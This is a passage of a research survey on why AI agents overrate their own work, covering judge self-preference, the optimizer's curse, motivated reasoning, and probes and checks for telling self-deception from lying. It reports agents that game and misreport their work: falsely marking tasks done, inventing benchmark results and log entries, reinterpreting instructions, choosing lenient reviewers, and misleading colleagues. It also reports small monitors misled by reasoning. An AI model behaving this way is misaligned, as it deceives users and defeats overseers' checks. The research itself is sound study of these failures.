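*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared where a judge ranked its own answer with where outside judges ranked the same answer. On medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, even with the models' names hidden. This was true even of a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1 percent of judgments. Judges were about equally generous to answers from other models in their own family. That points to a shared style or shared beliefs about medicine, and makes a judge's stake in its own success a poor explanation.

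*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) tested for self-preference using text that none of the judges had written, so they could not favor their own writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rated their own and one another's choices. When the source was hidden, self-preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

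They then labelled each set either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. All ten judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own, by an average of about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and it made no difference whether the label was true.

This result is closer than it appears to Khullar and colleagues' finding that stated authorship hardly matters, since a shift of 0.4 points on a seven-point scale is not far from one of up to half a point on a ten-point scale. The quality of a story idea is also a matter of taste, so a label has more room to influence its score than that of a patch that either works or doesn't. The effect may also be small in stronger models. *Section 4b*, which summarizes part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that telling the model Claude had written a transcript changed its rating by less than 0.2 points out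 of 10. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 showed clearer favoritism.

An agent that reviews all work leniently can look biased toward its own. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three AI agents wrote research papers and reviewed one another's work. Kimi Code was the most lenient reviewer, but it gave its own papers an average of 5.0, lower than the 6.2 and 5.7 it gave the other two agents' papers. Someone who saw only its reviews of its own papers might have mistaken this leniency for favoritism.

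### The optimizer's curse

An agent that submits the option it rates highest also tends to overrate that option, even without a motive to do so. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and calculated its size in simple cases.

Suppose the shop's agent drafts five fixes for the double shipping charge, each deserving 5 points out of 10. The agent's ratings contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, as likely to be too high as too low. It submits the fix with the highest rating, which probably came out on top because its error was favorable. The largest of five such errors averages 1.16 points, so the agent will rate its chosen fix at about 6.2 on average. With two drafts, it overrates its choice by an average of 0.56 points, and with ten, by 1.54.

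The effect does not depend on the options being equally good, as a short proof in Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, makes clear. Let v be an option's true value and r its rating. Call the option with the highest rating a and the option that is truly best b. Since b is at least as good as a, and a has at least as high a rating as b,

r(a) − v(a) ≥ r(a) − v(b) ≥ r(b) − v(b).

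The last term is the rating error for one particular option, which averages zero because the ratings are unbiased. The first term, which is how much the agent overrates its choice, therefore cannot average below zero.

The excess shrinks when the options differ more, because luck is then less likely to determine which one is chosen. It is 0.85 standard deviations for three equally good options, and 0.54 if their true values are one standard deviation apart. Smith and Winkler originally gave the second figure as 0.22 and corrected it in 2007. The excess also shrinks when the options share the same errors. An agent that has misunderstood the shop's shipping rules may overrate all five drafts by the same amount. Choosing among them then adds little further error, but all the ratings are still too high.

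Smith and Winkler recommend moving each rating toward what one would have expected beforehand. If the drafts' true quality varies as much as the rating error, only half of the top draft's apparent lead is real. With five drafts and the same 1-point error, the top rating would be about 1.6 points above the average draft, but that draft would be only about 0.8 points better.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the same effect in systems that improve themselves. Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, producing four versions at a time, and a program kept the best version if it beat the current one on a small set of questions. The score was a count of correct answers, so it did not depend on any model's opinion of itself. With a set of 16 questions, the final score was still 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on questions not used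 for selection. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. After the first rewrite, most new versions were worse than the version they were meant to replace.

The optimizer's curse could make an agent sincerely overconfident whenever it tries several approaches and reports the one that looks best. It may have contributed to the high estimates that Kaddour and colleagues recorded after the work was done. If a coding agent picks the patch that looks best to it, an assessor built on the same model may share the errors that made the patch look good. But the curse cannot explain the estimates made before the work, because there was no patch to choose yet, and those averages were already between 64 and 99 percent.

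The curse also cannot explain self-attribution bias, because Khullar and colleagues compared ratings of the same patch, and any luck in choosing that patch would affect both ratings equally. Nor can it explain why an agent claims to have read files it never opened, because that claim doesn't depend on a noisy estimate.

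## How reasoning bends toward a verdict of success

An agent's rating of its own work shows its conclusion but not the reasoning behind it. The chain of thought sometimes shows that reasoning, and in a few cases researchers have used it to trace how an agent went from an unfavourable measurement to a favourable verdict.

### A benchmark that never reached the target

In an August 2026 experiment, researchers asked DeepSeek v4 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to speed up the software behind a web dashboard. A page of 18 charts, each with 50,000 points, had to appear in under 150 milliseconds. Earlier work had brought the time down to about 250 milliseconds. The agent could measure the time with a benchmark script. It was to mark its changes as ready if it reached the target, and otherwise to leave them as a draft and undo them.

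In one run, the machine happened to be under heavy load. The script returned these median times, in milliseconds:

164, 811, 795, 180, 795, 173, 807, 165, 187, 170

The agent fairly concluded that the script was unreliable, because jumps from about 170 milliseconds to about 800 and back suggest that something else was using the machine. The agent had good reason to set aside the four slowest readings. But the other six average 173 milliseconds, and even the fastest, at 164, is over the limit of 150. Since load slows a program down, the agent could have argued that the true time was somewhat lower than 164, but it had no measurement of the whole page below 150.

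The agent then timed the data preparation step separately and got 129 milliseconds. This was also reasonable, since a smaller test can show whether a change has helped. But drawing the page involves other steps, which the agent estimated at "~20ms?". It added the two numbers, got 149, and wrote, "That's under 150ms!"

By this point the agent was applying a fair doubt about its measurements only where it favored a verdict of success. The median for the measured part was 129.4 milliseconds, so everything else had to take less than 20.6. The agent already knew both the measurement and the target when it chose 20 as its estimate for the rest, and a guess one millisecond higher would have reversed the verdict. It had also just noted that the full program must set aside several blocks of memory, but it left this step out of its sum. Its standard of evidence was inconsistent too, since it rejected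 measurements of the whole page as too noisy but accepted a sum that was partly a guess and whose measured part came from the same overloaded machine.

Finally, the agent changed the question. It marked its changes as ready with the remark that "on a stable system, it should be under 150ms", which no reading from this machine could contradict. (It also reported a benchmark result that it had never obtained.)

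The researchers then added noise. Each reading had a 50 percent chance of coming back as a random number between 700 and 800, and the project's notes warned that other users' work could slow the machine. The agent regularly used the noise to justify marking its changes as ready without confirming that they met the target. It passed off failed work as ready more than ten times as often when it had this kind of excuse, and it seemed unworried that an automatic test might catch it.

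The excuse was weak because half the readings were unaffected, so five runs of the script would include at least one clean reading 97 percent of the time. An agent that still couldn't tell whether it had succeeded could have left the changes as a draft. A bias toward concluding that it had succeeded therefore explains these results better than confusion does. However, the added noise only made the page look slower, so we don't know whether the agent would have been equally suspicious of a misleadingly fast reading of 140 milliseconds. Giving it such a reading would test more directly whether its doubt was one-sided.

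### From "all files" to "all staged files"

An agent can also reach a verdict of success by reinterpreting the task. The same researchers asked DeepSeek v4 Pro to write a script that checks a project's code for a certain kind of error whenever someone saves changes to the project's history. The script had to check all Python files in a folder and block the save if it found an error. The agent then had to save a change of its own, but the folder already contained 258 errors.

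In 69 of 100 runs, the agent did not fix the errors. It typically wrote a script that checked only "staged" files, which are the files included in the change about to be saved. The agent's change contained only a marker file with no code, so the script found no errors.

Many real scripts of this kind check only staged files, because that is faster, so the agent may have written one out of habit. But it often still took the task to cover only staged files when the instructions added that a grader would make sure the script ran on every Python file in the folder. In its reasoning, it treated "all Python files" as though it could mean "all staged Python files". Habit is a weaker explanation in those cases, because the instructions had almost ruled out that reading.

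### Training the conclusion first

Neither experiment shows where the bias came from, because the researchers did not control how DeepSeek had trained its model. Howe and Carroll created the bias themselves, using reinforcement learning to make Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, favour one kind of answer. They then gave it written principles that favoured the opposite and examined how it reasoned about the conflict.

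In one of the five settings, training rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, and the later principles told it to consider the risks and avoid harm. In the other four, the model advised people choosing between a safe and a risky option, or between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Training rewarded one option and the principles favoured the other, with a separate copy of the model trained toward each option.

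In each of ten training rounds, the model wrote 16 replies to every question and learned from the best and worst. The rewards did not directly favour any kind of reasoning. Even so, as the models followed the later principles less, they increasingly misread those principles or played them down in their reasoning. A model told to favour long-term benefit recommended taking an immediate gain, partly because "I may not even need it in a year". Another argued that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry enough to fight racism.

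The most telling comparison is between a copy that learned to prefer safe options and another that learned to prefer risky ones. Each justified its trained preference on the same set of questions, despite principles that required the opposite. As in Kunda and Klein's trivia game, only the favoured conclusion differed, so the content of the questions cannot explain both results.

Howe and Carroll measured the change by having Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a larger model, score each chain of thought from 1 (fully genuine reasoning) to 5 (fully motivated). The scores rose over training in all five settings. One of them also scored 50 examples by hand, and matched Gemini's score exactly in 27 cases and came within one point in 46. In one case, the two scores were at opposite ends of the scale. All 50 examples came from one setting and one round of training, so this check provides little evidence of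 how well Gemini judged the harmful requests.

The prompts may have encouraged some of the excuses. In the four advice settings, Howe and Carroll asked the model what it thought the right answer was before it worked through the principles, which invites justification after the fact. When they simply told the model to follow the principles, it obeyed more often, but motivated reasoning still usually increased with training, though less smoothly. They ran each experiment only once.

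The study shows that rewarding a conclusion can be enough to make a model produce reasons for it. But the model it tested, Llama 3 8B, is much smaller than the models that run today's agents, and it was not judging its own success.

### A monitor persuaded by the reasoning

Developers often use small, fast models to monitor larger ones because running a large monitor on everything is expensive. Motivated reasoning could mislead such a monitor even when the chain of thought is faithful. Howe and Carroll tested this with the original Llama 3 8B as the monitor. It judged whether an answer followed the principles, first from the answer alone and then from both the answer and the chain of thought.

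Over training, it became more common in every setting for the monitor to correctly flag a violation when it saw only the answer, but approve the same answer after reading the reasoning. The trend disappeared when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the monitor instead, and the reasoning misled it on at most 2 of about 60 items at any stage.

Part of the increase in the small monitor's errors occurs because the model breaks the principles more often, which gives the monitor more chances to be wrong. The researchers reported the number of errors, not the error rate. They also counted only the cases where the reasoning hurt the monitor's judgment. A chain of thought may have helped the monitor catch other violations, so the result does not show that monitors do better without one.

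One common way to save money is to have a small monitor pass suspicious cases to a larger one. Howe and Carroll point out that this fails if the reasoning convinces the small monitor, because it then won't pass the case on. The gap in ability between the monitor and the model it watches probably matters more than the monitor's absolute size. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was also a low-cost model, but it was much more capable than the model it monitored.

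### Doubts that agents argue away

Newer and larger models also find reasons to set aside their own objections. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company in which AI agents divide up work on behalf of employees. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, must each take a different task. One task involves working with Bob, which both privately refuse to do because of past harassment. Each is well prepared for the task with Bob and has privately described herself as "substantially underprepared" for the other. Their agents have instructions to keep private matters private, while other agents press them for reasons.

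An agent that wants to keep its employee away from Bob can reveal its real reason, refuse to explain, give in or mislead. Of 140 agents built on seven open models, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Of these, 41 made false claims, such as saying that Alice was well suited to the other task, and 66 misdirected their colleagues by presenting a true consideration as their real reason.

Taraz and colleagues then examined the reasoning of 86 agents. These were the 66 that misdirected and the 20 that had recognised in their reasoning that a claim was false before making it. A judge model looked for any point where the agent doubted its planned message, and classified what happened to the doubt.

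| Verdict | What the reasoning did | False claims | Misdirection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated | Argued the doubt away and treated the claim as true | 12 | 14 | 26 |
| Substitute | Checked a different statement that was true, and left the doubt unanswered | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Acknowledged | Still called the message false or a cover story, but justified sending it | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Unresolved | Raised the doubt and never returned to it | 1 | 5 | 6 |
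| Resolved | Found support for the claim, or narrowed it to something true | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrected | Removed or replaced the claim | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No objection | Never doubted the message | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| No majority | The judge's three attempts disagreed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **20** | **66** | **86** |

In one motivated case, Carol's agent noted that calling her strong for the task "would contradict her self-assessment". It played this down, decided "it's not a lie", and told colleagues that the task was "a real fit". In a substitute case, an agent doubted whether its employee was prepared, then reassured itself that she had discussed related questions with a colleague for weeks, which was true but did not make her prepared. Agents in the acknowledged group were more candid with themselves, and some called their message a white lie.

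Of the 86 agents, 50 either argued a doubt away or answered an easier question. With a stricter confidentiality instruction and a slightly different set of models, the figure was 70 of 93. The zero for corrected claims doesn't show that doubts never stop agents from misleading people, because the table includes only agents that had sent a misleading message.

Unlike the people Kunda described, many of these agents wrote down the opposing evidence first. But they still seemed to need a justification, and they mostly built it from real facts, such as past projects. It is less clear whether they believed the justification. An agent that writes "it's not a lie" may have changed its mind, or it may just have found wording that lets it continue.

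A related experiment shows that agents can also use evidence one-sidedly without fooling themselves. A colleague asked Alice for an hour of help at 4 p.m., the only time Bob could meet. In 14 runs with open models, Alice's agent said the 4 p.m. commitment was fixed and cited it as a reason not to work with Bob. The agent had considered moving the commitment in 11 of those runs, but it never offered to do so for Bob's task. In 13, it treated the commitment as movable when that helped it get the other task. In all 14, the agent identified Bob as the real obstacle in its reasoning.

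Taraz and colleagues also added an instruction never to lie on the employee's behalf. Among 100 agents, the number making false claims fell only from 30 to 28, but the number that made one without first recognising it as false rose from 9 to 16. The researchers suggest that the instruction led agents to skip doubting their claims instead of becoming honest, though they consider the effect small. If they are right, asking an agent to be honest could make its dishonesty harder to spot in its reasoning.

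The agents in this study had a clear motive, which many other studies lack, but it was to protect an employee. They were making claims to colleagues about a person's skills and schedule, not judging whether they had completed a task. The counts cover only open models, because developers of closed models do not release the models' full reasoning.

### Four recurring moves

In these cases, agents reach the conclusion they favour by discounting unfavourable evidence, stopping the search early, redefining the goal and filling gaps with favourable guesses. An agent can do any of these for legitimate reasons, so doing so indicates motivated reasoning only if the agent does it more when the truth is unwelcome.

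Agents often discount unfavorable evidence about their own tasks. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that attempted 361 tasks using ordinary desktop software. The agent failed 71 of them but claimed success in 64 of those failures, and in 61 of these claims it mentioned no obstacle. Its claims of success were right 81 percent of the time, almost exactly its overall success rate, so they gave a user little help in telling which tasks had succeeded.

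The agent had often noticed that something was wrong. Phrases such as "going in circles" or "not working" appeared in 83 percent of failed runs and 45 percent of successful ones. Failed runs were 2.4 times as long, which explains some of the difference, but they contained about seven times as many such phrases. In one run, the agent wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then reported it as done. The agent never used the option to declare failure. Yet when the same underlying model was asked to screen tasks before any work began, it correctly refused 20 of the 27 impossible ones. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception. Some of the agent's doubts may have faded after it tried something else that seemed to work.

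Agents also ignore evidence when they have no obvious reason to. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analysed agents working on scientific problems such as identifying chemicals. In 68 percent of the transcripts, an agent gathered a result and carried on without using it. In 53 percent, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. The rate of ignored evidence was highest (82 percent) in procedures where the agent mostly had to follow known steps. That looks more like a habit of carrying on than a preference for a particular answer. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better, but the results suggest that agents don't always have a motive when they overlook an error message.

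Stopping the search early is easier to test, because researchers can count what an agent does after it finds an answer. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four agents invented medical records and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure was alcohol in some cases and a COVID-19 vaccine in others, with the same numbers for both. All four agents already considered alcohol a much more likely cause. The exposure was harmful in one version of the data and harmless in another. Yang counted the commands each agent ran after its first correct analysis.

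| Agent | Harmful: result fits belief (alcohol) | Harmful: result conflicts (vaccine) | Harmless: result fits belief (vaccine) | Harmless: result conflicts (alcohol) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16.0 | 19.2 | 14.2 | 17.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the agent worked longer when the result conflicted with its belief, though some of the differences are tiny. Checking a surprising result more carefully is also good practice, so the extra work alone does not show bias. The agents' choice of final analysis is stronger evidence. In the first version of the data, where the exposure is harmful, an analysis that wrongly adjusts for events after the exposure hides the harm. Opus chose this analysis as its final answer in 66 percent of the vaccine runs but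 only 6 percent of the alcohol runs. In the harmless version, the same mistake creates a false link to cancer, and Gemini and GLM sometimes chose it for alcohol but never for the vaccine.

These agents were protecting a prior belief rather than a claim about their own success, but an agent that expects its fix to work is in a similar position. It may accept the first passing test but investigate a failing one until it finds a reason to dismiss the failure.

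How much an agent redefines its goal depends on how much its instructions leave open to interpretation. Yang gave GLM-5.2 the data showing harm again, first stating exactly which effect to estimate and then also marking which measurements came after the exposure. The share of vaccine runs in which it found harm rose from 12 percent with the original instructions to 28 percent with the first change and 46 percent with both. With alcohol, it found harm in every run under all three sets of instructions. Clearer instructions narrowed the gap between vaccines and alcohol but didn't close it. Similarly, DeepSeek v4 Pro kept its reading of "all files" after the researchers had explained what they meant.

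Favourable guesses are the hardest to detect because they can look like ordinary estimates or inventions. Eight of the 41 agents that made false claims in Taraz and colleagues' simulation invented an event or a record. One said Alice had "direct context" for a task because she had prepared for a meeting the week before, but the record contained no such preparation. None of the eight had noted in its reasoning that the claim was false. That could be self-deception, but language models also make things up when they have nothing to gain. The judge counted only inventions that supported the agent's case, so these eight cases cannot show whether the agents' mistakes tended to favour them.

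## Telling self-deception from lying, habit and honest error

When the shop's agent reports that all tests pass although none ran, it may be mistaken, lying, repeating a stock phrase, or have talked itself into believing the claim. The wording is the same in every case, so researchers need other evidence. They can tell the agent that its claim will be checked, ask it directly, compare its reasoning with its answer, or read its activations.

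### What each explanation predicts

Suppose the owner tells the agent, just before it writes its report, that another program will rerun the test suite. A lying agent should expect to be caught, so it should stop lying or switch to a lie the program can't detect. An agent that believes its report should still make the same claim, and so should one that writes from habit, because it makes the claim whether or not the claim is true.

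A direct question is better at exposing habit. An agent may report success only because finished work usually ends with a cheerful report. "Did the test suite start?" doesn't prompt that kind of report, so an agent with no settled belief may check the transcript and answer correctly, while a self-deceived agent can be expected to defend its claim.

| Explanation | After someone announces a check | When asked directly | Reasoning compared with answer | Activations |
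|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Still claims success | Repeats the claim unless it rereads the evidence | Both indicate success | Little sign of failure |
| Self-deception | Still claims success, or looks again | Repeats and defends the claim | Both indicate success, after the reasoning explains doubts away | Some sign of failure, perhaps only early on |
| Lying | Stops, or tells a lie the check can't catch | Repeats the claim if lying still pays | The reasoning admits failure and the answer does not | Clear sign of failure |
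| Habit | Still claims success | Answers correctly | The reasoning barely discusses the claim | Could be either |

An announced check can therefore identify lying, but it does little to distinguish self-deception, habit and honest error from one another. Self-deception and honest error are the hardest to tell apart because both involve a sincere false belief.

### Announcing a check

In the dashboard task, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to meet the time limit without making the charts look worse, and it knew that the automatic test for both requirements wasn't working. In one run, it met the time limit by making the charts look worse, marked its work as ready and left the damage out of its description. It had undone similar changes twice earlier in the run, and it noted several times in its reasoning that nothing would check the charts' appearance. Only 2 of 77 runs were like this.

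The researchers went back to a point just before the agent decided to cheat, added a notice that the test was running again, and let the agent continue from there many times. The misreports stopped. A control notice saying the test was still not running had little effect, so a reminder of the test doesn't explain the change.

The agent excused the altered charts by writing that they "might be considered a feature, not a bug". It may have half believed this, since the test would reject any altered chart whatever the agent thought of it. But the agent evidently expected to fail the test, so honest error and blind habit are poor explanations for this run.

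The same notice had a very different effect in the run with the noisy benchmark, where the agent had argued its way to an estimate of 149 milliseconds. The agent marked its work as ready in 76 percent of continuations without the notice (73 of 96) and 96 percent with it (55 of 57). The threat of exposure should have deterred a liar, and the agent probably believed the notice, because the same model took it seriously in the other run.

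Either sincere belief or indifference would explain this result. In some continuations, the agent reasoned that it would use the automatic test to check its work and try again if the test failed. An agent that thinks this way is relying on the test to settle whether it met the target, rather than really claiming that it did, which may be why the rate went up instead of staying level. The agent was told to mark the work as ready only if it had succeeded, so marking it as ready was still a misreport, but it doesn't require self-deception.

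Letting an agent choose how its work is checked would better show whether it believes its claim or is indifferent to whether the claim is true. The researchers tried this with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on a stricter version of the task in which an agent writes a script to check a project's code. After the agent finished, they let it choose between a reviewer who would look at one small file and a reviewer who would also run the script. When the agent had taken a shortcut that running the script would reveal, it almost always chose the narrow review. In an honest comparison run, it always chose the thorough one. An agent that believed in its work would have no reason to avoid the thorough review. If DeepSeek were offered a similar choice in the noisy-benchmark run, it should be happy to have the page timed on a quiet machine if it sincerely believed its result, and have no preference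 if it was indifferent.

GPT-OSS-120B also adapted to checks as one would expect a liar to. In another task, it had to find a hidden number using only unreliable hints, but it often looked the number up. The researchers told it that a grader would read the log of its guesses. The cheating rate barely changed, from 41 of 98 runs to 45 of 94, but the agent invented log entries in 26 of those 45 runs.

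The agent cheated much less when it was told that a grader would review its commands, which would expose the cheating. In some of the cases where it still cheated, it reasoned that the rule might not be enforced. If an agent misreports its work even after being told of a check, this is therefore evidence of sincerity only if the agent believes the check will happen.

Averages can also hide differences between runs, since the same model can apparently be calculating in some and unconcerned in others. DeepSeek took fewer shortcuts on the script task when it expected a senior engineer to read the script than when it expected a simple pattern-matching program, and it often guessed what the program would look for. But in other runs of the same task, it kept its convenient reading of the instructions and reasoned that the grader would tell it if dissatisfied.

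### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

If an agent is lying, what it writes in its reasoning should differ from what it tells the user. After GPT-OSS-120B had worked on the script task, the researchers asked it whether the task was fully complete and correct. In 92 percent of cases, the model noted in its reasoning that it was not, but it disclosed this in its answer in only 33 percent. In the number task, the figures were 62 and 15 percent. The model therefore withheld a fault it had just noted in at least 59 percent of cases in the script task and 47 percent in the number task.

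The researchers also asked the agent to summarize how it had found the number, and told it that the summary would count toward its grade. The agent cheated in 50 of 89 runs, and in 46 of those 50 it described a legitimate search that had not produced its answer.

These results are strong evidence of lying, because the false answer comes right after the admission. But an agent can notice a fault without concluding that the task is incomplete. In one script-task run, the agent listed several faults in its reasoning, guessed that an evaluation would look only at the final files, decided that the work was "likely OK", and then answered yes. This looks less like a plain lie than like the behavior of the agents in Taraz and colleagues' simulation that argued their doubts away. In an example from the number task, by contrast, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had cheated and should confirm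 completion anyway. To learn how much of the gap is lying, researchers would have to sort the cases by what the agent concluded in its reasoning, not just by whether it mentioned a fault.

Agreement between an agent's reasoning and its answer is much weaker evidence than a gap between them, because the two also agree when the agent is sincere, when it writes from habit, and when training has taught it to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning.

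### Invented results without a plan

In the noisy-benchmark run, DeepSeek's final description included a benchmark result of under 150 milliseconds, which the agent had never obtained. The researchers had the agent write this description 100 times from the same point, and it fabricated measurements in 38 of them. They consider this too frequent to be a random slip. Yet the agent's original reasoning contained no plan to deceive. The agent conceded that it couldn't get a clean benchmark and moved on to the description.

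Like the shop's agent, this agent made two claims: that the page was fast enough, and that the benchmark had produced a clean measurement. It may have sincerely believed the first. But it had just written that it couldn't get a clean measurement, so honest error and self-deception are both poor explanations for the second. The remaining explanations are habit and lying without writing down the intention.

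Habit is plausible because descriptions of performance work normally include a benchmark result, and a model that fills in the usual sections will put something there. The researchers saw the same pattern across five tasks and 20 models, where the reasoning before a seriously misleading report was often just a remark that it was time to summarize the work. They suggest that training may have rewarded this style of report. One of the tasks required a screenshot that the agent had no way to take. In 22 of 175 runs, DeepSeek used a stand-in image and didn't mention it. In one of those runs, it wrote in its reasoning that reviewers would see that the image wasn't real, which is some evidence that it wasn't trying to deceive them.

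An agent may be lying even if its reasoning shows no intent to deceive. When an automated reviewer asked DeepSeek whether anyone had verified the time limit, the agent invented benchmark results in 109 of 691 replies. In one of the 691, the agent noted in its reasoning that the reviewer couldn't check, then gave a misleading reply. The researchers point out that the same consideration may have influenced other replies without appearing in the text. Telling the agent that the reviewer would rerun the benchmark might distinguish lying from habit, because an agent that was lying should drop the invented number, while one writing from habit should keep it.

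If habit is responsible, models that overclaim should also make things up when they have no task to finish. The researchers asked 20 models how to use a command-line tool that does not exist. Models that nearly always invented an answer also tended to cheat on an impossible coding task. But the correlation came mostly from models at the extremes, and a related measure, whether models hid a failing test, gave a weaker result. Models from the same company also tended to score alike, so some developers may have worked harder on both problems.

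Robots and other embodied agents raise the same difficulty. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), agents often reported success after making no progress at all. They may have misjudged the situation or reported success as a default way to end the run, and their behavior alone can't show which. Some models also made the opposite error. InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 runs but failed to report this in 201 of them, usually because it kept moving around. These errors fit confusion or habit better than a general tendency to declare success.

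### Asking the agent directly

Agents often admit the truth when someone asks, as Greenblatt's and Ghosh's did, but they may have discovered it only then, by rereading the transcript. A question like "Did you complete all of it?" also hints that the answer is no, and models tend to agree with what users seem to think. Researchers could measure this effect by asking the same question of agents that had finished. If those agents also admitted to shortcomings, admissions would be weak evidence of what an agent knew. To rule out rereading, researchers could ask shortly before the agent writes its report. An agent that answered correctly and then wrote a false report would have had the truth available when it wrote the report.

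When an agent readily admits the truth, that counts against the kind of self-deception in which it defends a firm belief. The admission fits better with habit, or with a lie that no longer seemed worthwhile. But agents don't always answer direct questions truthfully, as GPT-OSS-120B's false answers show.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) calls a statement a knowing falsehood if the model believes it is false. It accepts any of three grounds for attributing a belief to a model: clear evidence in the conversation, a true answer once researchers have removed the pressure to say otherwise, or training that must have instilled the belief. This makes it practical to build lie detectors, which is the paper's purpose. But the definition can't show whether agents deceive themselves. Under the first ground, the shop's agent counts as knowing that its tests never ran because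 the error message is in its transcript, so it would be stating a knowing falsehood even if it had explained the message away. Removing the pressure and asking again is a fairer test, though there is the same uncertainty about whether the new answer reflects the old belief.

An agent asked directly whether it succeeded can also repeat the error that the question is meant to reveal. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked their decision models whether the last step had worked. On phone screens, the three open models they compared scored 60 to 62 percent, averaged over steps that had worked and steps that had failed, where guessing would score 50. The models scored higher in the household game, at 75 to 97 percent, because a failed action there produced the message "Nothing happens". A sincere wrong answer to a direct question may therefore show only that the model still relies on a misleading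 log.

### Reading activations

An agent's activations might provide evidence that doesn't depend on what it writes. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained probes on the activations of three small coding models to predict whether their runs had succeeded. Across nine settings, the better of their two methods had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for a measure based on the probabilities the models assigned to their own words. The activations therefore seem to have contained information about failures that the models didn't express.

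But a probe can score well by recognizing hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these success rates has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task its AUROC is 0.50, because it gives every attempt at a given task the same score.

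They then probed two open models that had each attempted 500 programming tasks ten times. The probes read the activations at several points during the first ten turns. When they compared successful attempts only with failed attempts at the same task, the average AUROC was about 0.51 for both models. Mammen and colleagues pooled results from different tasks, so some of their probes' success may also reflect task difficulty.

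Difficulty can be read from a model's activations. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used activations to predict whether models would solve math and coding problems before the models began to answer. For one model on math problems, the AUROC of a simple probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as the model reasoned for longer, although a more flexible probe recovered most of the loss. Because the models had not yet done any work they could judge, this signal is closer to an expectation than to a judgment.

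The near-chance results come from early in a run, when an agent may not yet have made the mistake that causes the failure, so they don't show that it is still unaware of the problem when it writes its report. In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' other data, predictors based on agents' visible behavior improved from an AUROC of 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Failures were also easier to predict for weaker agents. Across 17 models, the AUROC within a task was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.50 for the two strongest, so the strongest agents' failures, which matter most, may be the hardest to detect.

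Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues changed only the screen in the phone experiments, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the results. Their probes therefore detected whether the step had worked. The probes were not relying only on telltale words, since a classifier that saw only the input text did much worse on phone screens overall, at 0.59.

To trace how this information affected the decision, they copied activations between matching cases, one layer at a time, and measured how much the decision changed. In a 32-layer model, copying layer 24 restored 60 percent of the screen's effect on the decision but only 25 percent of the effect of a false claim of success in the log. Copying layer 30 restored 62 percent of the claim's effect. The screen's effect appeared in earlier layers than the log's, though the screen's total effect was small.

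The models had no reason to prefer success, and a probe can find information that the rest of the model never uses, so this result doesn't show that a model detects the truth and then suppresses it. The researchers train the probe on labelled examples of success and failure, but the decision model may never have learned to keep going in response to the same pattern.

The same kind of gap appears when models judge other agents' work. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models transcripts of failed runs and asked which step had caused the failure. With the best of three ways of asking, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters named the right step in 14 percent of the shorter transcripts. A probe on its activations found the right step in 48 percent, though the probe, unlike the model, had learned from labelled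 transcripts. When the researchers linked the parts of the model that seemed to locate the failure to the parts that wrote its answer, the model's accuracy rose to 30 percent, so some of the information missing from its earlier answers was usable. The model had no stake in these runs, so a gap between activations and answers is not by itself a sign of lying or self-deception.

### Whether "motivated" adds anything to "badly calibrated"

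An agent that claims success more often than it succeeds is badly calibrated. A skeptic could say that this is all we know, and that calling the agent's reasoning "motivated" only suggests that the model has wishes, which it may not.

The best support for the skeptic comes from a model that had no incentive to answer wrongly. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions did follow, but the model said yes every time. A probe told valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96. This doesn't show that the model was hiding what it knew, because its preference for "yes" over "no" was also usually stronger when the conclusion was valid, and by itself gave an AUROC of 0.89. The preference was never weak enough to produce a "no". Moving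 the cutoff between the two answers, a change to a single number, raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. Giving it four worked examples had almost the same effect.

An agent that always reports success could have the same fault if its training gave it far more practice at claiming success than at admitting failure. It would seem to be in denial, but adjusting a single cutoff would help it. The skeptic's account also fits Kaddour and colleagues' assessors, which overrated patches they had no stake in.

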